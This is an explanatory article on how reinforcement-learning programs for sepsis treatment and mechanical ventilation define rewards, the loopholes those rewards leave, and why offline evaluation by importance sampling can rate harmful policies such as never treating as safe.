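Tan and colleagues checked this directly using records from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. They calculated each patient's total reward under several formulas and compared it with the patient's outcome. The table shows rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A good reward should have positive values in the first and last columns and negative values in the other two. All three formulas include a terminal reward for survival.

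| Reward | Days alive without organ support, first week | Time until shock resolved | Death in hospital | Condition at discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.64 | 0.41 |
| Survival, SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.63 | 0.40 |
| Survival and vital signs | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.48 | 0.41 |

Adding SOFA and lactate did not make the reward track any of these outcomes more closely. The reward correlates strongly with death because its formula includes survival. Its correlation with the time until shock resolved is almost zero, smaller than the 0.10 that Tan and colleagues got from a reward trained on shuffled labels.

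One reason may be that the formula mostly rewards change. A patient whose lactate falls from 8 mmol/L on arrival to 2 after days in shock can earn many points, while one whose lactate stays at 1.5 earns almost none. A weak correlation between patients makes a high return poor evidence of a quick recovery. It does not prove that the reward favors bad treatments, because crediting improvement is reasonable when comparing treatments for the same patient.

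## Is survival a safe reward for sepsis treatment?

The lab-value formulas depend on weights that nobody has justified clinically. A reward for survival alone needs no such weights, and a treatment cannot earn it by improving a blood test while the patient dies. The AI Clinician learned from such a reward, and Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the treatments it selected had, on average, reliably higher value than those doctors chose. Other researchers then rebuilt the method or trained similar programs, and some of these programs advised little or no treatment for very sick patients.

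### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

The developers took about 17,000 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and divided each stay into four-hour steps. They used k-means clustering to sort these steps into 750 groups with similar patient measurements, and each group served as a patient state. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes these states as memoryless. The program cannot distinguish a patient who has just arrived from one who has been getting worse for two days if their current measurements match.

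The developers then estimated how likely a patient in each state was to move to every other state by the next step under each of the 25 dose combinations. This takes a table of 750 × 750 × 25 entries, or about 14 million. The records contain only about 247,000 steps (17,100 patients with an average of 14.4 steps each), so at least 98% of the entries are empty. Each pairing of a state with a dose combination has 13 steps on average, but common treatments have far more and rare ones have few or none.

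The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. According to Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the developers used in-hospital death instead when they had no 90-day data.

The program found its policy by *policy iteration*, which alternates between two calculations. It starts with any policy π and works out the value of each state under that policy:

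V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × [r + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and P is the probability from the table. For each state, the program then switches to the dose combination *a* with the highest

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)]

and repeats both calculations until no dose changes. The result is the best possible policy for the table, though not necessarily for patients. The developers built 500 versions of the states and table, derived a policy from each, and kept the policy with the highest estimated value. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses matched this policy. That comparison was not randomized, so the patients whose doses matched may have been less ill.

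In a 2019 reply to their critics, Komorowski and colleagues described testing the table by simulating 2.5 million virtual patients, treated as doctors would have treated them. The simulation predicted a mortality of 22.47% and an average of 14.51 steps, close to the real figures of 22.5% and 14.42. But this tests the table where data are most plentiful, so it is weak evidence about treatments that doctors seldom gave.

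### No treatment during low blood pressure

Jeter and colleagues asked for the AI Clinician's code in October 2018. When they had not received it after several months, they rebuilt the method from its description. They used one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. (Sun and Tang list this study as using four-hour steps, so ten of the 13 studies on their list used that step, not 11.) About 40% of these patients died, and Jeter and colleagues estimated that the rebuilt program would have lowered that to roughly 30%.

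For one patient, the program recommended no treatment between hours 20 and 35, when the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of the time.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model trained on a small fraction of their data. Every patient in its training data had received both drugs, so it also had no examples of patients from whom doctors had rightly withheld one. They called the patient "cherry-picked" and pointed out that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. Something outside the data probably explained that decision. They added that their own policy gives, on average, more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors do.

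One patient's case can't show how often a policy makes this mistake, and a high average dose doesn't rule it out. A policy can give more vasopressor to most patients and still withhold it from the sickest. Stronger evidence comes from Gottesman and colleagues, whose learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Their group included three of the AI Clinician's developers.

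Similar programs can also err in the other direction. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) looked for cases where a sepsis model recommended surprisingly aggressive treatment or predicted surprisingly good results. They simulated each patient's course under the learned policy, and clinicians compared it with what had happened in hospital. The model tended to recommend high vasopressor doses, possibly because few patients had received them. It also predicted that patients would leave hospital while still on vasopressors, which is clinically implausible.

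### How a reward for survival can favour no treatment

Both errors can arise from the same shortage of data. Suppose one state contains very sick patients, and doctors gave 400 of them a high dose of both drugs and 60% died. Without discounting, this treatment has a value of 40 − 60 = −20. Three other patients in the state received neither drug and two survived, so giving neither drug has a value of about +33, and policy iteration selects it.

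Now suppose that 80% of such patients would die without treatment. The chance that at least two of three survive anyway is about 10%. However, the program compares 25 dose combinations. If doctors had tried each of the 24 rarer ones on three patients, and each had a true mortality of 80%, the chance that at least one would have two or more survivors is about 93%. The combination that looks best could be no treatment or an extreme dose.

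Besides luck, another possible cause is that the three untreated patients were less ill than their measurements suggested, which a doctor at the bedside could have seen. If so, more data of the same kind would not correct the estimate, because doctors would keep leaving the healthier patients untreated.

The AI Clinician's limit on rare treatments deals with the first problem. It would exclude a combination that doctors tried on three of 403 patients. It does less about confounding, which can also distort the estimates for common treatments.

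Peng and colleagues point out that a single reward at the end also makes it hard to tell which decision was responsible for the outcome. If a patient receives 13 good doses and one harmful one and then dies, all 14 precede the same reward of −100. The program can distinguish the harmful dose from the good ones only by comparing many patients who were treated differently at one step and similarly afterwards.

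A single dose probably has a small effect on survival. If the wrong dose raises mortality from 20% to 21%, it lowers the average reward by 2 points, while the rewards for survival and death differ by 200. A randomized trial would need about 25,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in mortality. The AI Clinician had data on about 17,000 patients in total, divided among 750 states.

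The program can also credit only the treatments it controls. The AI Clinician does not control antibiotics, so if doctors who gave a certain dose also tended to start antibiotics earlier, the program could credit the dose with lives that the antibiotics saved. Gottesman and colleagues' ventilator-only program overused ventilation for a similar reason.

### Would short-term rewards help?

Jeter and colleagues wanted to add short-term rewards, such as one for keeping blood pressure normal. They argued that fluids and vasopressors treat episodes of low blood pressure, not the infection itself. Vasopressors work almost at once, so blood pressure in the next hour directly shows whether a dose worked, whereas survival at 90 days depends on everything that happens to the patient. In their view, rewarding only survival prevents the program from learning how doses relate to blood pressure. The program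 may then leave low pressure untreated or give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal.

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that avoiding low blood pressure matters but answered that nobody knows which pressure is best, and that the right target probably varies between patients and over time. Citing trials, they also wrote that pursuing better blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation could worsen survival. For blood pressure this is an overstatement, since they say in the same reply that trials comparing pressure targets in sepsis found no difference in mortality. The ARDS Network trial, which they cite for oxygenation, and the trial of 546C88, which they do not mention, are better support. They added that doctors often give too much fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, and that experienced doctors warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good".

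These two positions are more compatible than they sound. Survival is harder to misspecify as a reward, although blood pressure is easier to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) accepts both points. It calls terminal rewards a sensible clinical objective but says they require a lot of data, which is a serious problem when the dataset is fixed. It also describes most intermediate rewards as ad hoc and says researchers typically do not check whether maximizing them is a reasonable clinical goal.

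Adding blood pressure to the reward therefore changes the goal to compensate for a lack of data. It also brings back the problem of choosing weights. If a designer subtracts one point for each hour below 65 mmHg, 15 such hours lower the return as much as a 7.5-percentage-point increase in the risk of death. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that small changes in such weights can greatly change the policy. Limiting the program to treatments that doctors often gave makes the estimates more reliable without changing the goal, but it also keeps the program from finding anything much better than current practice.

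### How step length changes what a program learns

Jeter and colleagues also blamed the four-hour steps. Suppose a patient's pressure falls to 50 mmHg for an hour, a doctor starts norepinephrine, and the pressure stays at 72 for the next three hours. The four-hour average is 66.5 mmHg. In the data, this looks like a patient with acceptable blood pressure who received a vasopressor, and a program may learn to give the drug to such patients.

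One solution is to pair each treatment with measurements from the previous step, which that treatment can't have changed. Sun and Tang do this in their study of step length, following separate work by Tang and others on how measurements and treatments are misaligned in time. But this can reverse cause and effect. If a patient's blood pressure falls and the doctor responds with a drug within the same four-hour step, the low pressure appears in the data as a result of the drug.

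Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens with insulin in intensive care, using MIMIC-IV records. They paired each change in the insulin rate with the glucose reading that led to it. When both fell in the same time step, matching the insulin change with the previous step made it appear to come before the reading. This happened in more than 70% of the pairs, and more often with longer steps. Averaging glucose over each step also hid many episodes of low and high glucose.

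They then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients with diabetes. A simulated doctor made decisions at irregular intervals, and three kinds of learning program trained on the resulting records. With the original timings, the two programs that tried to improve on the simulated doctor succeeded. With four-hour steps, all three did worse than the doctor, and up to 60% worse than with the original timings. Estimates from the four-hour records nevertheless predicted good results. These figures may not apply to sepsis, because the simulated doctor's intervals were random, whereas real doctors tend to act sooner when a patient deteriorates.

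Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on sepsis records from 18,377 intensive-care stays. They concluded that one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable policies overall, provided the program used a fixed estimate of what doctors would do. The differences were small. Their reward is 100 for survival and zero for death, so without discounting, a policy's value is its estimated percentage of survivors. The doctors' value was 94.09, and the policies with the fixed estimate scored between 91 and 98. In 15 of their 16 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval included the doctors' value. Almost all the policies chose a low dose of fluid and no vasopressor most often, and their choices differed substantially from the doctors' choices.

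Shorter steps can also make it harder to learn from a reward for survival. An average stay in the AI Clinician's data contains 14 four-hour decisions but 58 one-hour decisions, all followed by a single reward. Shorter steps also change the effect of the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.99, postponing a death by one day reduces the penalty by 6% if steps last four hours and by 21% if they last one hour. To keep the reduction at 6% with one-hour steps, a designer has to raise γ to about 0.9975.

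Sun and Tang report a single discount factor of 0.99 for training, so their comparison of step lengths also compares different hourly discount rates. Their reward does avoid one fault of the ±100 version, because a death is worth zero whenever it happens and a program gains nothing by merely postponing it.

### Survival until when?

Researchers who reward survival define it differently. Raghu and colleagues gave the terminal reward for surviving the intensive-care stay, while the AI Clinician's developers gave it for 90-day survival. Sun and Tang counted patients as survivors if they were alive at discharge or when the record ended, and each record covers at most 80 hours.

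How long a patient must survive to earn the reward changes who counts as a success. In Sun and Tang's data, 5.9% of patients died, compared with 21% within 90 days in Gottesman and colleagues' data. Both groups came from MIMIC-III and met the same definition of sepsis, though Sun and Tang left out very short stays. If the groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the patients who died within 90 days would earn the full reward under the shorter definition of survival.

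An early cut-off is a particular problem with fluids, because their harm can appear days later. A program could earn the reward by getting patients through the first three days with treatment that harms them in the second week. Similarly, in the NICE-SUGAR trial, the harm from intensive glucose control was clear at 90 days but not at 28. Survival to discharge also counts a patient as a success if they go to a hospice and die there a week later.

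A 90-day reward counts these deaths, but it also depends on much that the program does not control. The AI Clinician's records cover an average of 58 hours per patient, less than 3% of the 90 days. Later infections, surgery and the quality of rehabilitation all affect who is alive at day 90. Such events should affect both groups about equally in a large randomized trial, but in hospital records they add noise to a reward that is already hard to learn from. They can also add bias if patients who received different doses also received different care afterwards.

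### What survival leaves out

A reward based only on survival does not account for the lasting physical, cognitive and mental health problems of many sepsis survivors. Suppose 80 of 100 patients survive on treatment A, 40 of them with a severe disability, and 79 of 100 survive on treatment B, 10 of them with a severe disability. If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, the average is 60 for A and 58 for B, so the program selects A, although many patients would choose B.

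To reward recovery as well as survival, a designer needs to know how patients fared, but intensive-care databases mostly contain measurements, treatments and dates of death. Tan and colleagues argue that such structured data often do not reflect broader aspects of a patient's course.

Survival can also conflict with what a patient wants. Some patients refuse to be kept alive by machines, and families and doctors sometimes agree to stop treatment that is only prolonging death. Assigning such a death a reward of −100 counts it as a failure, even if the patient received the care they had asked for. A policy that kept the patient on vasopressors until the record ended could earn +100 under the shorter definition of survival.

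These deaths also distort what the program learns about other patients. Suppose 100 patients in one state received a low dose of vasopressor. For 40 of them, doctors were withdrawing treatment, and all 40 died. Of the other 60, 12 (20%) died. Another 100 patients received a high dose, and 40 of them died. Among patients whose doctors were still trying to save them, the low dose had half the mortality of the high dose. But if the program's data omit the withdrawals, they show only 52 deaths on the low dose and 40 on the high dose, so the program learns to give the high dose.

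This error pushes the program towards more treatment and confounding by severity pushes it towards less, but the two may not cancel out. If a program stays close to doctors' usual choices but cannot identify why they stopped treatment, it may also recommend stopping treatment for a patient who wanted it to continue.

A designer could give partial credit, such as 100 points for survival without a severe disability, 50 for survival with one and zero for death. Two survivors with a severe disability would then count the same as one survivor without one. Patients disagree about such trade-offs, and a person may change their view after living with a disability, so a single number cannot represent all of these views.

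## What should a ventilation reward count?

With mechanical ventilation, designers face the same choice between rewarding survival and rewarding measurements that respond sooner. Rewarding those measurements is more complicated here because a program that controls the ventilator can set, or quickly change, several of them.

*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) describes VentAI, which chooses FiO2, PEEP and breath size every four hours. Each setting has seven levels, which gives 343 combinations. Later programs control more settings. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that controls six, with 26,880 possible combinations, of which only 1,870 appear in the records of its 12,572 patients.

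The ventilator has to supply enough oxygen and remove enough carbon dioxide, but the settings that do this can injure the lungs. Large breaths and high pressures damage them, too little PEEP lets the air sacs collapse, and high concentrations of oxygen are toxic. Oxygen readings can look good while this damage is happening, as they did in the ARDS Network trial.

### Raising the reading without healing the lung

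FiO2 has the most direct effect on oxygen readings. Suppose a patient on 40% oxygen has an oxygen pressure in the blood (PaO2) of 50 mmHg and a saturation of about 85%. A program raises FiO2 to 60%, and within minutes PaO2 is 75 mmHg and saturation about 95%. Doctors grade ARDS by the ratio of PaO2 to FiO2, which has not changed:

50 / 0.4 = 75 / 0.6 = 125

This is a simplification, because extra oxygen helps less when blood flows through parts of the lung that receive no air. But a reward for saturation above 88% would go from zero to its maximum even though the lungs had not recovered at all. It would also give the program no reason to lower FiO2 again.

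Rewarding the ratio would remove this loophole but leave another, because more PEEP can raise the ratio by holding air sacs open while also increasing pressure in the lungs.

### Rewards for coming off the ventilator

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (Prasad, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) rewards a program for progress in weaning patients, which means getting them to breathe without the machine. Every ten minutes, the program decides whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of sedation to give. Waiting too long to remove the breathing tube raises the risk of pneumonia and lung injury, while removing it too early may force doctors to put it back (reintubation).

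The reward gives points for vital signs within range and subtracts points when one changes by more than 20% between steps. It also subtracts points for time on the ventilator and for reintubation. Coming off earns a large reward, minus a penalty for each of these criteria that the patient does not meet:

- saturation of at least 88%
- FiO2 of at most 50%
- PEEP of at most 8 cm of water

A program that reached 88% saturation by raising FiO2 or PEEP would fail one of the other two criteria. Prasad and colleagues' program did not control those settings, but the same criteria could limit a program that did.

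The reward has no term for death, and Prasad and colleagues excluded patients who died in hospital, reasoning that better weaning would probably not have saved them. Excluding these patients can still hide harm. Suppose doctors take 100 patients off the ventilator early, and 70 do well, 15 need the breathing tube again and 15 die. They take 100 similar patients off later, and 80 do well, 15 need the tube again and 5 die. Among the survivors, the success rates are 82% (70 of 85) and 84% (80 of 95), so early removal looks almost as safe as later removal.

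Prasad and colleagues also found that their results depended a lot on how they weighted the reward's components, and they suggested inferring a reward from doctors' decisions instead.

*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (Chang and Kuo, 2026) adapted this reward for programs that do control FiO2, along with the ventilator's breathing rate. The program gains 10 points if a simulated patient meets the criteria for six hours in a row and loses 10 otherwise. Each hour, it also loses one point and gains a third of a point for each of three vital signs in range. When all three are in range, the hourly total is zero, so the program gains nothing by delaying.

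Among the sickest simulated patients, the best program met the criteria in 95% of runs, after an average of 16 hours. A policy that imitated doctors' recorded choices met them in 39%, after 55 hours. Part of this gap may come from the definition of success. A patient with 98% saturation on 60% oxygen does not meet the criteria, but might as soon as someone turned the oxygen down to 50%. Doctors may leave the oxygen higher for a while, which would delay meeting the criteria even if the patient's lungs were equally ready. The simulation also ends before anyone removes the breathing tube, so it cannot show how many patients would need it again. It does not include PEEP either, so a patient who depends on high PEEP can count as ready.

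When Chang and Kuo raised the final reward from 10 to 100 points, several programs met the criteria sooner. But the programs also chose more settings that doctors had not used in similar patients, and fewer runs succeeded.

### Rewards for survival at 90 days

VentAI used the same reward as the AI Clinician, +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not. It chose breaths of 5 to 7.5 mL/kg about three times as often as doctors did, which agrees with the ARDS Network's finding, and it chose FiO2 above 55% much less often than doctors did.

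Peine and colleagues estimated VentAI's average return at 83.3, compared with 51.1 for doctors. With rewards of ±100, a return of 83.3 implies a mortality of at most 8.4%, because (100 − 83.3) / 200 ≈ 0.084 and discounting can only lower that limit. The actual 90-day mortality was 15.8%. For the estimate to be right, VentAI would have to prevent nearly half of all deaths by changing three ventilator settings. In the ARDS Network trial, smaller breaths prevented less than a quarter of deaths, and those patients had especially vulnerable lungs.

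Two of Peine and colleagues' examples are even harder to believe. A 46-year-old man with end-stage kidney disease and an 82-year-old man with fluid around the lungs both died within 90 days. The model predicted returns of +96 and +98 for them under VentAI's settings, which would mean each had at least a 98% chance of survival.

As in sepsis, a reward for survival can credit the program's ventilator settings with the effects of other care. It also does not count lasting harm, in this case to the lungs.

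Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the survival reward, scaled to ±1, and added a reward for improvement in APACHE II, a severity score in which higher is worse. The printed formula rewards a worsening score, presumably because of a sign error. They removed FiO2 from the score so that their program, DeepVent, would not choose a normal-looking FiO2 when a patient needed more oxygen. They removed breathing rate for the same reason.

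The nine remaining measurements include temperature, sodium and level of consciousness, but none measures oxygen. Blood acidity, which changes with carbon dioxide, is the closest to a measure of lung function. DeepVent cannot earn this intermediate reward by raising FiO2, but it also earns nothing directly for correcting dangerously low oxygen.

The discount factor changed the goal further. Kondrup and colleagues trained DeepVent with γ = 0.75. A record covers up to 72 hours, or 18 four-hour steps, so at the first decision of a full record the final reward is multiplied by 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.0075. The difference between survival and death then adds only 0.015 to the total reward. If the nine measurements keep their original APACHE II points, they span 44 points, and a one-point improvement in the first step adds 1/44, or 0.023. Early in a long record, DeepVent's training therefore rewarded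 improving the score by one point more than preventing a death.

In an evaluation that counted only survival, DeepVent scored 0.743 and doctors scored 0.502. Without the APACHE II reward, DeepVent scored 0.729, so the added reward made little difference to estimated survival. Training used a discount factor of γ = 0.75, which can't produce scores this high unless many records lasted only a few hours, so the evaluation probably used a higher one.

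### Rewarding lower pressure

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a measure of possible lung injury. *Driving pressure* is the pressure at the end of inhalation minus PEEP, or roughly the extra pressure that pushes each breath in. Peine and colleagues describe solid evidence for keeping it below about 15 cm of water. The final reward is again ±1 for 90-day survival, and the intermediate reward is

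r = 0.5 × (fall in APACHE II / highest APACHE II in the data) + 0.5 × (fall in driving pressure / highest driving pressure in the data)

The program sets both PEEP and the pressure of each breath, so it controls driving pressure almost directly. It can earn this part of the reward by turning the pressure down, whether or not the lungs have improved. Lowering the pressure is less of a loophole than giving extra oxygen, because lower pressure itself protects the lungs. But it also makes breaths smaller, and if they become too small, carbon dioxide builds up. The only intermediate penalty for that is a worse APACHE II score.

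Dividing by the highest value in the data makes the weight depend on a single record. If the highest driving pressure is 40, lowering a patient's pressure from 20 to 12 earns 0.1 points. Without discounting, a 5-percentage-point fall in the risk of death would earn the same amount. If one faulty reading of 80 remains in the data, the same drop in pressure earns half as much.

On hospital records, the new program had an estimated return of 0.87, compared with 0.79 for DeepVent's method and 0.46 for doctors. Yu and colleagues then tested the policies on 98 simulated patients and checked whether each patient had acceptable oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak pressure. The new program succeeded in 48.0% of cases, four patients more than a policy based on doctors' recorded choices (43.9%). DeepVent's method succeeded in 34.7%. The two tests measure different things, but a hospital that used estimated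 return to choose between DeepVent's method and doctors would have picked the one that did worse in the simulator.

### Counting ventilator-free days

Trials of ventilation often use *ventilator-free days*, which combine survival with time on the ventilator. In the usual version, a patient who is alive at day 28 scores 28 minus the number of days on the ventilator, and a patient who dies before then scores zero. A patient who comes off the ventilator after 6 days therefore scores 22 if they survive to day 28, but zero if they die on day 20.

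Yousuf and colleagues use a variant that credits the days between coming off the ventilator and death:

| Days on ventilator | Outcome at day 28 | Usual score | Yousuf and colleagues' variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Alive | 22 | 22 |
| 6 | Died on day 20 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 | Alive | 14 | 14 |
| 28 | Alive | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Died on day 3 | 0 | 0 |

Under both versions, a patient who survives 28 days on the ventilator scores the same as one who dies on it, even if the survivor later goes home. Yousuf and colleagues wanted to distinguish patients who died on the ventilator from those who came off it first. But their variant also gives the patient who died on day 20 the same score as one who survived after 14 days on the ventilator.

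An average of ventilator-free days can also hide extra deaths. Suppose 30 of 100 patients die on treatment A and the survivors each spend 8 days on the ventilator. The average is 0.70 × 20, or 14.0 days. On treatment B, 34 die and the survivors each spend 6 days on the ventilator, so the average rises to 0.66 × 22, or 14.5 days, despite four more deaths.

### Comparing three rewards

Yousuf and colleagues argue that mortality depends too much on the underlying disease to measure the quality of ventilation. With clinicians, they built a reward for each hour from ventilator-free days (VFD) and seven safe ranges:

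r = weighted share of measurements in range − 1 + w × VFD/28

Here w sets how much ventilator-free days count. Three of the seven measurements, PaO2 and two measures of oxygen saturation, together carry half of the safe-range weight. In the earlier example, raising FiO2 from 40% to 60% would bring all three into range and add 0.5 points per hour. The ranges have upper limits, 80 mmHg for PaO2 and 96% for saturation, so adding still more oxygen earns no extra points.

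The reward can also favour an early death over a long recovery. Death stops the losses, as it does with the negative glucose reward, and this reward has no separate penalty for death. The following example uses an illustrative w of 0.2 and the discount factor of 0.99 that Yousuf and colleagues used for one of their programs. A patient who keeps 70% of the weighted measurements in range and comes off the ventilator alive after 20 days has a return of about −24, while one who keeps only 30% in range and dies on the ventilator after a day has a higher return, about −15.

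To compare rewards, Yousuf and colleagues trained the same type of program on each and averaged its estimated values, Q, over every patient's time on the ventilator. They then calculated the rank correlation between these averages and two features of the patient's course:

| Reward | Correlation with safe-range reward | Correlation with time on ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days and safe ranges | 0.37 | −0.33 |
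| Mortality alone | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| Mortality and safe ranges | 0.04 | −0.33 |

The correlation of 0.37 indicates that the first program assigned higher values to patients who stayed within the safe ranges. It does not show that following the program would keep patients there, since less severely ill patients tend to stay in range under many ventilator settings. It also cannot show that staying in range improves recovery.

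The test also favours the first reward, because it measures agreement with something already in that reward. Mortality alone has no safe-range term, so its correlation of −0.04 is unsurprising. The comparison between 0.37 and 0.04 is fairer, since both rewards include safe ranges, but it depends heavily on the size of the mortality reward, which was ±100. Keeping an extra 20% of the weighted measurements in range for a day adds about 5 points, while survival and death are 200 points apart. A smaller mortality reward might have produced a higher correlation. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) uses an adjustable weight on the intermediate reward to set this balance.

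Yousuf and colleagues' primary objective was shorter ventilation, and the three rewards hardly differed on that measure. For the published version, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* (2026), they chose the reward with a method that weighs several objectives together, to consider each clinical goal more fairly.

### VentPilot

Another system, VentPilot (Lee et al., *Journal of Intensive Care*, October 2026), learns from hospital records and incorporates the preferences of intensive-care doctors. Those preferences can reflect trade-offs that are hard to write as a formula, but also mistaken beliefs, such as doctors' earlier faith in tight glucose control.

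Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) describes a study in which Lee and colleagues compared patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice with those whose care was further from it. The study included 4,296 adults, and data from 3,002 of them were used to develop the system. Closer agreement was associated with 5.0 more ventilator-free days among 283 patients at a hospital in Seoul and 3.1 more among 1,011 patients at the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

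These differences are associations, because no one assigned patients to treatment guided by VentPilot. As with the AI Clinician, the patients whose care matched the advice may have been less ill. Suppose 100 patients with mild lung disease average 22 ventilator-free days and 100 with severe disease average 10, whatever ventilator settings they receive. Doctors' choices match the advice for 80 of the mild cases and 20 of the severe ones. The matching group then averages 19.6 days and the other group 12.4, a difference of 7.2 days even though the advice has no effect.

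Lee and colleagues weighted the patients to make the groups more comparable, but weighting can reliably correct only for differences that the records capture. They acknowledge the limits of a retrospective study and call for clinical evaluation of VentPilot's safety, usability and effect on patients.

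## Why does offline evaluation approve bad policies?

VentAI's estimated return implied that changing three ventilator settings could prevent nearly half of all deaths. Estimates like this come from off-policy evaluation, which uses only past records and can give a dangerous policy a high score. This is true of methods that give more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the new policy, methods that predict outcomes with a model, and doubly robust methods, which combine the two.

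### Reweighting the recorded patients

*Importance sampling* starts from the probability of a patient's whole course. Under a policy π, this probability is

P(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment *a* in state *s*, and the P terms describe how patients start out and how they respond. Now divide the probability of a course under the new policy, π_e, by its probability under the behaviour policy, π_b. A patient's response to a dose does not depend on who chose it, so the P terms cancel. What remains is the patient's weight, with one ratio for each step:

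w = [π_e(a₀|s₀) / π_b(a₀|s₀)] × [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × …

If doctors gave a treatment to 40% of patients in some state and the new policy would give it to 80%, a patient who received it counts double. The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the recorded returns, G, over all N patients:

V = (1/N) × Σ wG

A course of treatment that is *w* times as common under the new policy counts *w* times, so the estimate is right on average. This holds only if, in every state, doctors sometimes gave each treatment the new policy would choose there. The recorded state must also include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. Doctors do not record the probability of each choice, so researchers have to estimate π_b from the same kind of records.

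The weights multiply, so they can become enormous. A ratio of 2 at each of 14 steps gives one patient a weight of 16,384. *Weighted importance sampling* therefore divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ wG / Σ w

Weighted importance sampling keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest returns in the records, but it introduces bias. If one patient has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that patient's return.

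Many learned policies choose a single treatment in each state, so the probability π_e they assign to any treatment is always 1 or 0. If a patient's doctors chose a different treatment from the policy even once, that patient has a weight of zero and drops out of the estimate.

### How never treating can look safe

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, each patient needs one treatment decision. Fifty have mild illness, and 10% of them die with or without treatment. Fifty have severe illness, and 50% of them die with treatment and 90% without it. Doctors leave the mild cases untreated and treat each severe case with 98% probability. Mortality is about 30% under the doctors' decisions and would be 50% if nobody received treatment.

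To evaluate a policy of never treating, importance sampling gives each treated patient a weight of 0, each untreated mild patient a weight of 1, and each untreated severe patient a weight of 50 (1/0.02). There is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that the records contain no untreated severe patient. The table shows the estimated mortality if five of the mild patients die, which is the expected number.

| Untreated severe patients in the records | Chance | Importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
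|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 5% | 10% |
| One, who dies | 33% | 55% | 55% |
| One, who survives | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Two, who both die | 15% | 105% | 70% |
| Any other result | 11% | varies | varies |

In the first row, the weighted method estimates 10% mortality, a third of the doctors' rate, for a policy under which half the patients would die. The unweighted method's estimates average 50% over many sets of records, which is correct, but the estimate from a single set can be 5% or an impossible 105%.

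A confidence interval may not reveal the problem. Researchers often calculate one by *bootstrapping*, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the same patients. If the records contain no untreated severe patient, no resample will contain one either. With 5 deaths among 50 patients, the interval would run from about 2% to 18%, far below the true 50%.

Another common check is the *effective sample size*, which measures how many patients in effect determine the estimate. A standard formula is

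ESS = 1 / Σu²

where *u* is each patient's share of the total weight. If 50 patients share the weight equally, the result is 50, and if one patient has all of it, the result is 1. With no untreated severe patient in the example, the effective sample size is a reassuring 50, while the estimate is wrong by 40 percentage points. With one who dies, it falls to about 4, although the estimate of 55% is close to the truth. A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one cannot show that the right patients are present.

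More data would solve this problem, since about 20 of 1,000 severe patients would go untreated. If the records omitted severity, however, all untreated patients would count equally. Nearly all of them are mild cases, so the estimate for never treating would be about 12% however many patients the records held.

The patients needed for the evaluation also become rare again when treatment spans more steps. If doctors randomly withheld treatment from severely ill patients at half of all steps, only one in 8,192 would go untreated for 13 steps in a row.

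### Which patients remain

Gottesman and colleagues found a similar problem in real sepsis records. They split their data at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and testing it on the remaining 3,855. On average, only 25 of the test patients had a weight above zero. They define this count as the effective sample size, and the formula above gives at most this number. Stays averaged 3.7 steps for patients with a weight above zero and 13 for the whole group, because doctors have fewer chances to depart from the policy in a short stay.

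As with the learned policy, the estimate for a policy that closely imitated doctors left out most patients. Gottesman and colleagues tested one that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for each state. Its estimate used only 167 patients, whose stays averaged six steps, and excluded more than 95% of patients.

They also tested whether the estimators could tell good policies from bad ones by comparing the learned policy with the doctors' own, a random one and one that never gave fluids or vasopressors. Unweighted estimates fell outside the possible range of −100 to 100 by many orders of magnitude. A weighted estimator that multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step ranked never treating as the best of the four. That policy's score came only from patients who had received neither treatment, and they were at low risk to begin with.

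The AI Clinician's evaluation had the same problem. Its developers used weighted importance sampling and, as Riachi and colleagues describe, chose whichever of 500 candidate policies had the highest lower confidence bound. Jeter and colleagues noticed that in the developers' figure, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They point out that nearly two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, so giving none often matched what doctors did.

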